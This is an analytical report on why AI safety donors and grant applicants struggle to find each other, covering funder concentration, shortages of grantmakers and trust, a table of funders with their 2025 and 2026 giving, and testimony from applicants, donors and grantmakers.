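# Why AI safety donors and applicants struggle to find each other, and whether intermediaries help

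## How AI safety projects find money

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it happens inside AI companies, universities and government institutes. Small nonprofits and individual researchers do much of the rest, and they depend mostly on grants, which are sums that a philanthropist or foundation gives for a stated purpose and does not expect back. In this report, a *funder* is anyone who gives such money, from a foundation with dozens of staff to a software engineer with savings. A *grantmaker* is a person who finds, assesses and recommends grants, usually of someone else's money.

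Funding for AI safety has grown fast. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2025 the largest funder alone, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and the main funder of 80,000 Hours), gave over $400 million. Even so, donors and applicants complain that they cannot find each other.

In April 2023, Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, reported that donors and applicants struggled to find each other. It had spoken to dozens of earn-to-givers, people who donate a large share of their income and usually have no staff to look into projects. They commonly said that they wanted to fund good safety work but didn't know where to find it. Applicants did not know how to find these donors either, and often knew of only one or two funders. Some thought it was "LTFF or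 bust", meaning that a refusal from the Long-Term Future Fund finished their project. That fund gave small grants to individuals and new projects, and took applications from anyone at any time, without an introduction. Nonlinear wrote that many people gave up before they had started.

This is a report of conversations, with no counts, from an organisation that was launching its own remedy (a single application that many donors could read). It is decent evidence that some donors and applicants felt stuck, but it doesn't show how many good projects went without money as a result, or whether a longer list of funders would have got them funded.

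### From search to payment

Suppose a researcher needs $30,000 for six months of work on detecting deception in language models, and a donor with $500,000 to give away would gladly fund such work. A lot still has to go right before the researcher gets the money.

Donors and researchers first have to learn that the other exists. Researchers need to know which funders there are, which of them take applications, and when. AISafety.com, a site that lists resources for the field, reported in *New AI Safety Funding newsletter* that project leaders had told it keeping track of all this can be "a pain". The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders, but one of them, Coefficient, usually finds its grants through its own research. Donors have a harder search, because small projects advertise less than foundations do. EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF, made this point when it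 introduced the LTFF's successor in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). It argued that donors on their own mostly notice organisations with communications staff and established networks, so they tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is often what needs the money least. EA Funds was asking those donors to give through its fund instead, but the argument still holds, since a researcher with no website is hard for donors to find.

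Then one of them has to contact the other. Foundations may have an application form, but individual donors rarely do, and they have reason to keep quiet. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, said of newly rich AI employees that once word gets out, anyone who can get their email or phone number "will just be knocking down their door". Donors who hide to avoid these requests are also harder for our researcher to find. Meanwhile, the researcher may be filling in five slightly different forms that ask the same questions, a complaint raised in *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) by the team behind that public database of funding opportunities.

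Assessment comes next, and it takes the most work. Someone has to judge whether the project would be worth doing if it went well, and whether the applicant could do it. Applicants may slant what they tell a funder, so grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and neutral experts. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers rely less on calculation than those in some other areas of philanthropy, and more on rules of thumb, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. Small requests take roughly as long to assess as large ones, or at least the time does not shrink in proportion. If an assessment costs $2,000 in staff time (an invented figure), that is about 7% of a $30,000 grant and 0.2% of a $1 million grant. This is one reason large institutions often avoid small grants. A donor with a day job and no background in machine learning has to do the same work with less time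 and knowledge.

After assessing a project favourably, grantmakers usually still need approval from a senior colleague or from the funder. They may agree to pay for only part of the plan, or promise more money if the project reaches certain milestones. A slow decision can lose applicants who have other options. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought it likely that a slower process would have lost them. Partial funding can also make a small project unworkable. If a donor offers $15,000 and nobody else has heard of the researcher, that money may not be enough for even a smaller version of the project.

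The last step is payment, which can be complicated. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), an outgoing LTFF manager explained that grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy had created legal complications and taken up disproportionate time. A fund can spread the cost of lawyers and payment systems over hundreds of grants, while a donor who makes one grant bears nearly all of it.

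A grant happens only if every one of these steps succeeds, so improving one step may not lead to more grants. If our donor has time to assess ten applications a year and already receives ten, telling a hundred more researchers about the donor won't lead to more assessments, though the ten applications assessed might be better.

### Waiting for applications, or going out to look

In what grantmakers call passive grantmaking, a researcher sends in an idea and someone judges it. In active grantmaking, the grantmakers decide what the field lacks and then look for a person to build it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, described identifying a critical gap, headhunting a strong founder, and helping the new project start quickly. One gap he named was the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies. A grantmaker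 can also encourage an existing group to take on a project. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, was well placed to run a fellowship in practical policy skills. 80,000 Hours reports that the institute had already considered the idea, and that his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

A request for proposals falls between the two: the funder publishes a list of what it wants, and anyone can answer. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, listed research areas and offered roughly $40 million over five months, for anything from quick funding for access to AI models to seed funding for whole organisations. Technical researchers who still thought the Long-Term Future Fund was their only option that year were overlooking the biggest funder in the field.

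Sophie Kim's *And how do we fix it?* (2026) describes problems with both passive and active grantmaking. Passive grantmaking requires the same person to see what the field needs and carry it out, which are unrelated skills. Active grantmaking depends on whom the grantmaker happens to know, and it requires long stretches of thought from people who are already behind on their application queue. A grantmaker may also persuade someone to apply, discover during the assessment that the person is a poor fit, and face the embarrassment of rejecting them. Kim would prefer to separate proposing a project from leading it. Her example is the Institute for Progress, a think tank that pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and helps find someone else to lead the work if the proposer does not want to.

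The balance between active grantmaking and open applications matters a good deal to someone with a $30,000 plan whom grantmakers don't know. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had moved staff towards active grantmaking because many gaps drew no good applications, and that it had closed an open call to make room. This is good for researchers whom grantmakers already know, since a grantmaker may approach them, but it leaves others with one fewer place to apply. EA Funds defends open applications because they turn up projects that nobody had thought to ask for.

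### Three things called fragmentation

The word "fragmentation" covers several funding problems that need different solutions. Suppose a small field has ten applicants and five funders, who together give $1 million a year.

*Money in few hands.* One funder gives $900,000 and the other four give $25,000 each. Every applicant knows all five, and a public register shows what each project needs and what each funder thinks of it. Nobody lacks information. But if the big funder dislikes some line of research, the most that everyone else can offer it is $100,000. (Strictly speaking this is the opposite of fragmentation.)

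In this case, each of the five funders gives $200,000. The register still exists, but the funders wait for people to apply. All ten applicants have heard of the same funder and no others, so it receives ten applications and the other four receive none.

*Information in private channels.* The money is still evenly spread and all ten applicants still apply to all five funders, but there is no longer a register, so what each funder learns stays in its own email. The funders carry out fifty assessments between them where ten might have been enough, each referee gets five phone calls, and no funder can see whether another has already paid.

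A directory of funders would help applicants who know of only one funder. It would not change how much money the dominant funder holds or reveal what referees said.

In AI safety the three conditions may well occur together, which is why people confuse them. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) says that most of the money is "distributed privately by a few large funds", which combines a complaint about privacy with one about concentration. Private channels can also mislead people about the field as a whole. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, someone weighing a career in research against earning to give recalls asking around for about six months without hearing from anyone that the field was short of money, despite knowing whom to ask.

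### What might be the real constraint

If the $30,000 never arrives, any of several shortages could be the cause. People in the field have argued for years about which shortage matters most. *How to turn money into AI safety* considers talent, training, vetting, research programmes and research groups as candidates. Judging whether intermediaries help requires distinguishing between five explanations.

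If the main problem were **too little awareness**, telling applicants about more funders should produce new grants without extra staff or money. Funders who take applications would say they see too few good ones. Most people rejected by one fund would not have tried another, and those who did would succeed quite often. If most applicants already apply everywhere, this explanation is doubtful.

If the problem is **too few people to assess applications**, money would sit unspent while the queue grew. Good proposals would wait for months or be refused for reasons unrelated to their quality, and hiring one more grantmaker would raise total giving, while a hundred more applications would not. Muehlhauser claims that at Coefficient, making one fewer hire usually delays millions of dollars in grants by another year. He was writing a job advertisement, so his claim deserves some scepticism, but closing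 an open call for lack of staff is the kind of behaviour this explanation predicts.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes assessed applications for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, objected in the comments. He asked how staff time could be the obstacle when he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and when his fund's temporary assessors had managed to direct millions within a month or two. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want support from other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's. It may have uses for the money that fall below Coefficient's bar. Its needs may have grown since the last grant, with nobody free to check again. Or it may be waiting in the queue. Only the last two reasons concern staff time. The first results from a few funders holding most of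 the money, and the second reflects a judgement about what the extra work is worth. An unfilled funding gap, the evidence people cite most often, therefore doesn't show by itself which shortage caused it.

Not all grantmakers agree that they mainly lack time to evaluate applications. The LTFF manager who announced the fund's closure doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck to spending billions well, and thought the field's ability to notice important ideas that others underrate mattered more.

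**Too little trust** means that a grantmaker could spend an afternoon on a proposal and still not know whether to believe it, though this is easy to mistake for a lack of time. If trust is the problem, publishing a list of projects would do little, but an endorsement from a respected reviewer would bring in money quickly. Newcomers would have more trouble raising money than well-known applicants with similar plans, and donors would prefer to let someone they trust choose. Manifund, a funding platform, offered this in *Announcing Manifund Regrants* to people who "don't know which projects need money". Some of this distrust is reasonable. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers about adverse selection, because a project that is still looking for money may be one that better-informed funders have already turned down for reasons they never published.

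Another possible explanation is that there are **too few good projects**. If so, funders with enough money and time to read applications properly would still refuse most of them, and independent assessors would agree. More publicity would bring in mainly weaker proposals, and projects that found money elsewhere after a refusal would tend to disappoint. EA Funds comes close to this view when it writes that "what's scarce is organizations", but it adds that how many people try to found something depends partly on how hard it is to get the first funding. A shortage of projects today could therefore be the result of difficulty finding money a few years ago.

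**Too little money** should be the easiest problem to spot. Funders would reject proposals they liked, and would grant any new money almost at once. But whether money is short can change within weeks. In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked projects and people, and that this had reversed in the past month or two. He was relying mostly on word of mouth. If he was right, Nonlinear's description from that April dates from just before the change, and evidence from one year may not apply to the next.

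Whether staff or money limits grantmaking can also depend on the size of the grants. In 2026 Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work and said that its limit was staff. The same year, EA Funds opened a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund for grants typically under $150,000. The new fund had about $1 million, and EA Funds told donors that it could find good uses for several times that amount.

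## Where the money comes from and how concentrated it is

No official body tracks AI safety philanthropy. The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, published by the funding platform Manifund. Its compiler pieces it together from grant lists, job advertisements and private messages. By 1 November 2026 it had grown from eleven funders to thirteen, including Manifund. In the table below, "staff" means the compiler's estimate of full-time posts devoted to AI safety, and a dash means the bulletin has no figure.

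| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Can anyone apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 | Mostly to specific calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises large donors) | $60M | — | $200M | 18 | No call open |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | — | $100M | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from donors in several countries) | — | — | $100M | 12 | No |
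| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons (joint funding rounds, new in 2026) | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15M | — | $40M | 1 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation) | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 | No call open |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | $0 | 0 | $11M | 1 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German investor Jan Beckers) | — | — | $10M | 2 | Yes |
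| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 | Yes |

### The largest funder's share

The 2025 column adds up to $566 million, and Coefficient gave 72% of it. Expected giving for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient would give 54% of it.

The compiler reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists: $324.3 million from a fund for AI, and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which may include work on other dangers. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, Coefficient put its 2025 commitments at $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). That is more than the total on the AI list, so the list must be missing some grants. The $351 million may also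 leave out AI policy, which its description doesn't mention. Using that figure, Coefficient's share of the 2025 total is 69%, so "about 70% of what the listed funders gave" is a fair summary either way.

The apparent fall to 54% is based on less reliable figures. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based on a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share of expected giving is 62%. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down. In August the same bulletin listed $350 million for Longview, which the compiler got by doubling a half-year figure. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its interests, including animal welfare. The 2025 total is probably a little low because it includes no figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million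 in its first 18 months.

Some money also appears twice in the table. AISTOF gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, nearly 30% of everything Manifund moved that year. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The compiler thinks such overlaps don't much affect the totals, which seems right.

Each row is a funding channel, and one donor can use several, so an applicant who counts rows can overestimate the number of separate funders. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's money, joined SFF's main round in 2026 and is paying for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, until then its only funder, is paying for the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. Someone who is refused by Coefficient and then applies to SFF gets new assessors, but nearly half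 of the money comes from the same donor.

### Where an individual can apply

Six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, just under 8% of the total. Another 38% is held by funders that currently have no open way to apply. Macroscopic accepts emails but does not answer most proposals, and Astralis refuses unsolicited requests. AISTOF has no application form, so the bulletin suggests posting a proposal on Manifund, with no guarantee of success.

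The remaining 54% comes from Coefficient. It has open calls for training programmes, events and similar work, and its capacity-building team will consider related proposals that don't fit any of them. Its newest call, Project Tailwind, is for founders of new organisations, with funding starting at $200,000. None of these options clearly suits our researcher's $30,000 request. In September 2026, BlueDot took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers.

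Grant sizes show the same split. Dividing money by grants gives a mean of $1.76 million for Coefficient in 2025, $390,000 for SFF, $58,000 for the LTFF and $41,000 for Manifund. Manifund supported 144 projects, 62% as many as Coefficient's grants, with 1.4% of the money. (In August the bulletin gave 234 for Manifund and 226 for Coefficient, which made the two look level. The newer Manifund figure counts distinct projects.)

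A few very large grants pull these means up. Stephen McAleese calculated both the mean and the median from earlier grant records in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had a mean AI safety grant of $1.67 million but a median of $257,000, about ten times the LTFF's median of $25,000.

BlueDot barely appears in the table because it began giving at scale only in 2026. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them that year. That is more than twice as many grants as all the funders with published counts made in 2025 combined. Most were "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. Our researcher could try BlueDot, but rapid grants are capped at $20,000 and the larger career grants are for people moving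 into the field full-time.

### How the field came to rely on one donor

AI safety has long depended on Open Philanthropy. McAleese estimated that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, compared with roughly $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the LTFF. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, was another large funder for a few months in 2022. It opened in February and had given perhaps $32 million to AI safety projects by August. In November the exchange went bankrupt and the fund closed. Many grantees who had received money after 11 August had to return it, so the collapse hurt existing grantees as well as people still looking for funding.

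The LTFF was the obvious place for small applicants to go, and in 2023 Nonlinear's applicants said it was "LTFF or bust". But the fund itself relied heavily on the biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its money in 2022. In 2023 the fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and made $6.67 million in grants. BlueDot is now in a similar position, although its chief executive says it has raised $71 million in all, much more than Coefficient's grant.

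Concentration probably increased after that. Coefficient says it more than doubled its commitments, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. SFF's giving fell from $41 million to $35 million over the same period. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

Meanwhile the LTFF, the best-known source of funding for a $30,000 request, nearly stopped making grants and then closed, while the field as a whole had more money than ever. Until 2024 it had made between 100 and 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million, but in 2025 it made only 20. For the first half of 2026, its public database lists 13 grants worth $0.69 million, and another EA Funds record lists 18 worth $1.52 million. It had about $3.7 million left when it closed in August. Around $2.8 million was to go to people who had already applied, mostly through the first round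 of Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund. By 1 November that fund had one full-time employee and had published no grants, and it warned applicants on its application form that replies would be slower than usual.

### The largest funder's case for more funders

Coefficient agrees that the field depends on it too much. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives four reasons why money from other donors would be especially useful.

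Coefficient's main donors decline some projects that its staff consider excellent, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Many grantees also need a mix of funders. A European policy group gains credibility from European money, and many of Coefficient's best grantees want less than half of their budget to come from any one source. If a group with that rule has raised $300,000 elsewhere, it can take at most about $300,000 from Coefficient's main donors. If another funder adds $100,000, the group can accept another $100,000 from those donors, and its budget grows by $200,000. Such a group can be short of money even though the largest donor has plenty, and more assessors at Coefficient wouldn't help.

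The third reason is that a dominant funder's mistakes go uncorrected. Coefficient admits it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and says it was glad AISTOF had been funding some of that research in the meantime. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, since Coefficient has no obvious reason to invent its own failure.

Finally, it argues that the field is underfunded. It puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That ratio implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The two figures may cover different kinds of work, and "about twenty" is a loose estimate. But if the wider total is roughly right, the bulletin omits many donors and the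 72% figure overstates how concentrated the field's funding is. Manifund's grants database, Trace, lists more than 800 funders, most of them presumably small.

From these four reasons, Coefficient concludes that it can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar its main donors spend on AI safety. It published no calculation for this estimate, which it made while inviting outside donors to take its advice. Following that advice is also in some tension with the third reason, because donors who do so give the grantee another funder but not an independent opinion.

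Coefficient's offer of help is for donors who give at least $250,000 a year. Longview looks for donors who give $1 million a year if they want its advice, or $100,000 if they want to use its private funds. A donor with $500,000 to give can get help from Coefficient, but most of the earn-to-givers Nonlinear spoke to probably can't.

### New money from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder in the field. Its "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, but also biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the grants it had been finalising since June.

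Some of the OpenAI Foundation's other giving is easier to trace, and is for purposes other than AI safety. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's headline commitments as AI safety funding would therefore be a mistake.

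Staff of AI companies are the other hoped-for source of donations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Trading began on 19 November 2026. OpenAI has not yet held its sale. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reported in September that the company's chief executive had said the sale had moved to 2027. By 1 December, it was expected in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

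Anthropic's share sale will not automatically fund AI safety grantees. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026), but KSL reports that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches employees' gifts of shares, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. If 1% of that went to AI safety in a single year, it would roughly equal what Coefficient expects to give the field in 2026, but nobody has promised that 1%. Charities for global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money, and at least one co-founder's next gift is to a savings programme for American children.

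Some organisations will also refuse this money. Astralis, for example, takes none from the major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient expects philanthropy to grow but says it is unclear how much will arrive or when. It is already funding organisations to expand because it thinks they need time to hire before they can use larger sums well.

### People who leave no record

Grant records list only the applicants who were funded. They leave out researchers who took jobs in another field after the LTFF turned them down in 2025, and people who never applied because they had heard the LTFF was slow or had never heard of SFF. The records therefore can't show why the LTFF went from making more than 100 grants a year to 20. It might have rejected more people, fewer people might have applied, or its part-time managers might not have got through the queue.

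## What applicants, donors and grantmakers report

Some people missing from grant records have described their experience on forums or in interviews, as have donors and grantmakers. Very little of this testimony comes from planned studies. Most people volunteered it, often while launching a funding platform or recruiting staff, and people who found funding easily had little reason to write about it.

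### Applicants

AISafety.com started its newsletter after several people running projects complained about keeping track of funders and deadlines. There may have been only a handful of them, but the site relies on volunteers and had less to gain from the complaint than most of the people quoted below.

Those people were already running projects, so newcomers probably know less. In 2023, a Stanford master's student who was raising money for research told an interviewer that it was still unclear who all the funders were. The student already had a grant from Open Philanthropy and an earlier one from another fund. The compiler of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also said they had known fairly little about the subject before starting work on it.

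Applicants may know a funder's name but not what it will pay for. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant recalled the regrants of the FTX Future Fund, which let chosen individuals give away its money on their own judgement. In his view, many recipients would never have thought to apply to an established fund, though people often dismissed the regrants by arguing that such a fund would have made them anyway. He also thought funders forget how little applicants know about what they are allowed to ask for.

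In 2024 Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, published a list of small projects that needed money, including the research group Arb's overview of the year's AI safety work. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that it planned to recommend $5,000 for the overview, which had raised about $10,000 by the time Open Philanthropy came across it. In an argument about whether it would have been worth Arb applying directly, the employee accepted that the published call did not obviously cover the project and that the form was slightly long for such a small sum. But the employee thought Arb could have filled it in in far less than two days and would have had an answer well within three months. The employee's team also made many grants of under $100,000.

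Manifund conceded part of this. It admitted that it had read "3 months or less" as "about 3 months", and said that outsiders easily mistake Open Philanthropy for a single funder with one way of working. Each side was defending its own service, and nobody had timed applicants filling in the form. Still, even people who run a funding platform had misjudged what the largest funder would consider, so our researcher with the $30,000 plan could easily make the same mistake and never apply.

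The length of the form matters most for small requests. Suppose an application takes two days, the applicant's time is worth $400 a day, and the chance of success is 50% (all invented figures). The application then costs $800 in time, which is nearly a third of the expected $2,500 from a $5,000 request but only about 0.3% of the expected $250,000 from a $500,000 request.

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seem to have a harder time. In a recorded conversation from 2026, Chen called its application the most complicated he had ever seen. He had applied on Manifund's behalf and had dealt with many other applicants who asked Manifund to receive the money for them. Oliver Habryka, the other speaker, runs the forum LessWrong and helped build SFF's selection procedure. He described having to enter answers in several forms and a separate document, where one omission could lose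 an applicant the grant. In one form, applicants have to explain why they need money quickly, even if they don't, because that form is the way into the main round. Habryka had a motive to find fault, since he was planning a rival platform, which became Lightcone Commons. But he had also spent years trying to fix the form, and he and Chen agreed on how bad it was.

Reports of slow answers are easier to check. SFF's main round for 2026 closed on 22 April and its recommendations appeared more than five months later, on 30 September, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. One applicant rejected by the LTFF reported waiting about ten weeks and then getting no feedback. Another asked for feedback and learned that the fund was too overwhelmed to give any. Manifund's *Find funding fast* contrasts funders that take months with others that confirm in days, though it was advertising some of the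 faster ones.

Rolling applications, which have no deadline, don't suit everyone. One applicant had probably applied to SFF more often than to the LTFF, mainly because SFF's fixed rounds made it clear when to try again. They also thought that, without a deadline, some people keep putting off their application and never apply.

Small applicants also have fewer alternatives than a list of funders suggests. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argued that newer funders often set large minimum grants and close quickly. It also argued that a project can be listed on Manifund without any potential funder looking at it, and that Manifund's public pages don't suit applicants who need to explain private circumstances. The LTFF was making the case for itself, but these points are plausible.

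It is much harder to say how often people give up after one refusal. Nonlinear found it common, and contrasted it with university applications and startup fundraising, where people expect many refusals. But Nonlinear often heard from people who were already dejected. Forum posts have the opposite bias, because the people who write them are still trying, and those who quit after the first rejection probably don't post. One experienced machine learning engineer described a year and a half of rejections from safety organisations, and later added that the post had led to a good position.

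### Donors

The founders of grantmaking.ai, a public database of funding opportunities, describe four bottlenecks that new donors face. They don't report any interviews, but their team includes an experienced, anonymous AI safety donor who is paying for the platform and its first grants.

- **Discovery.** Projects look for money in private emails and chat channels that a new donor cannot see.
- **Repeated evaluation.** Each donor puts together the same picture of a project from scratch.
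- **Stale information.** An outsider can't tell whether a project already has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000.
- **Hidden expert opinion.** What experienced grantmakers think of a project stays in private conversations.

A donor with $500,000 might hear about forty projects and have to email all forty to find out which still need money. She might then call the referees of the ten that interest her, without knowing that a grantmaker at Coefficient had called the same people last spring and was unimpressed by four of the projects. A shared, up-to-date record could spare her most of the emails and some of the calls, but it would include the grantmaker's opinion of those four only if the grantmaker was willing to write it down.

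Grantmakers have reasons to keep their notes on applicants private. A participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that criticism is often about the applicant rather than the idea, and that the more donors can read it, the more likely it is to reach the applicant. The critic gains nothing by sharing it and may make an enemy. Another participant noted that grantmakers usually stop investigating once they are fairly sure a project is below their bar. By then they may have only a vague idea of how far below, and would need to do more work before they could defend a harsher judgement to other funders. Private notes might therefore contain less expert opinion than donors hope.

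Positive opinions should be easier to share. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* asked Open Philanthropy to list projects that its grantmakers thought were good but its main donor did not want to fund. The grantmakers have already assessed these projects, so publishing the list would take little staff time. But it might embarrass the donor, and some projects would not want to be on it. Coefficient now shares such recommendations privately with large donors.

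Habryka puts more weight on trust. In the conversation with Chen, he described a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has different interests and is hard to supervise. A founder who has made a fortune is usually busy with something else and needs somebody to give the money away. The results of a grant are much harder to judge than a company's sales. A dishonest or merely self-interested adviser could take 5% of the money ($10 million from a $200 million fortune) or favour grants that sound good on a quick reading. Few people would hand most of their wealth to a stranger on those terms, so founders end up hiring someone they already know well or putting off giving.

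On this view, a better database would not be enough, because donors still wouldn't know whose judgement to trust. Habryka thinks GiveWell, a charity evaluator, once got around this problem by publishing its reasoning in enough detail for donors to check. He thinks this helped win over Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, and complains that Coefficient has largely stopped publishing its own reasoning in such detail. He criticises Longview more harshly, saying it avoids grants that might look odd to its donors. He expects many Anthropic employees to feel let down within a year or two, once they realise how many grants their advisers never showed them.

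Habryka proposed a platform where donors see which grants their money would pay for before they commit it. Lightcone Commons now offers this for a 3% fee, so his criticisms of Coefficient and Longview are also criticisms of competitors. Some evidence in the same conversation counts against him. Chen said he was puzzled that Anthropic employees who could already sell shares seemed to be planning to give mostly through Longview. If that is right, these donors do trust an adviser, or trust the people who recommended one. Habryka answered that they have no good alternative, and that people who recommend Longview are exaggerating because they fear the money will otherwise never reach charity. If he is right, donors who lack trust will sometimes give anyway.

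The trust argument is more persuasive for people with large fortunes than for the earn-to-givers Nonlinear spoke to. Someone with $20,000 to give isn't going to hire staff, and these donors complained that projects were hard to find. It's unclear whether they would fund the projects once they found them.

### Grantmakers

Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient in 2026 after two and a half years as a grantmaker, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams alone, which is roughly consistent with his estimate but would put the world total towards the upper end of his range. If 60 people handle the $1.85 billion that the listed funders expect to give in 2026, each is responsible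 for about $31 million, or about $62 million if there are only 30 people.

Hazell's account of what he saw at work is better evidence of a grantmaker shortage than a high ratio of dollars to grantmakers, because one person can approve a $100 million grant. He reports that proposals that might well have been good enough regularly waited too long or were rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Promising ideas for new organisations went unexplored for the same reason. 80,000 Hours says several funders told it they were worried about finding enough grantmakers, and that one call for proposals can bring in 500 projects.

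Hazell wrote to persuade people to become grantmakers and was about to join Astralis. The 80,000 Hours guide recommends the career, and its author used to work at Coefficient. But both writers have inside knowledge, and admitting that good applicants were rejected for lack of time isn't flattering for a grantmaker.

When a reader asked Hazell why rich foundations don't just hire more people, he said that Coefficient has little trouble attracting bright young applicants, but much more trouble finding people with perhaps six or more years' experience who can manage others and set strategy. He said organisations are also cautious about giving anyone authority over large sums, because a busy manager can't check a grantmaker's judgement as easily as a colleague can check a research paper. He added that Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. By his rough count, its grantmaking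 staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Its commitments to AI safety more than doubled from 2024 to 2025 alone.

This answer makes the shortage of assessors look a lot like Habryka's shortage of trust. Foundations have candidates, but few whom they would trust with $30 million a year. Their hiring pages suggest something similar, since a funder desperate for staff would normally advertise. In mid-October 2026 Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles, and by 1 November the bulletin reported none at Longview, Macroscopic or Astralis either, although all four accepted general expressions of interest. They may have just filled their vacancies, or had no managers free to train more recruits.

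AI safety funders may also be hiring grantmakers from too small a pool. The former head of CAIP, an advocacy group that worked on AI legislation in the US Congress, checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. One person had spent a decade raising money for mainstream charities, three had worked at mainstream nonprofits for a few years, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs at such nonprofits. He showed the five funders a draft a week before publishing, and says their corrections did not change the main finding.

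The census comes from an advocate who had a stake in the argument, since he thought these grantmakers gave too much to research and too little to advocacy like his own. LinkedIn profiles can omit jobs, and the census doesn't show that people from traditional foundations would choose better AI safety projects. But it weakens the claim that suitable people don't exist, because the funders he examined had apparently recruited hardly any professional grantmakers from other fields.

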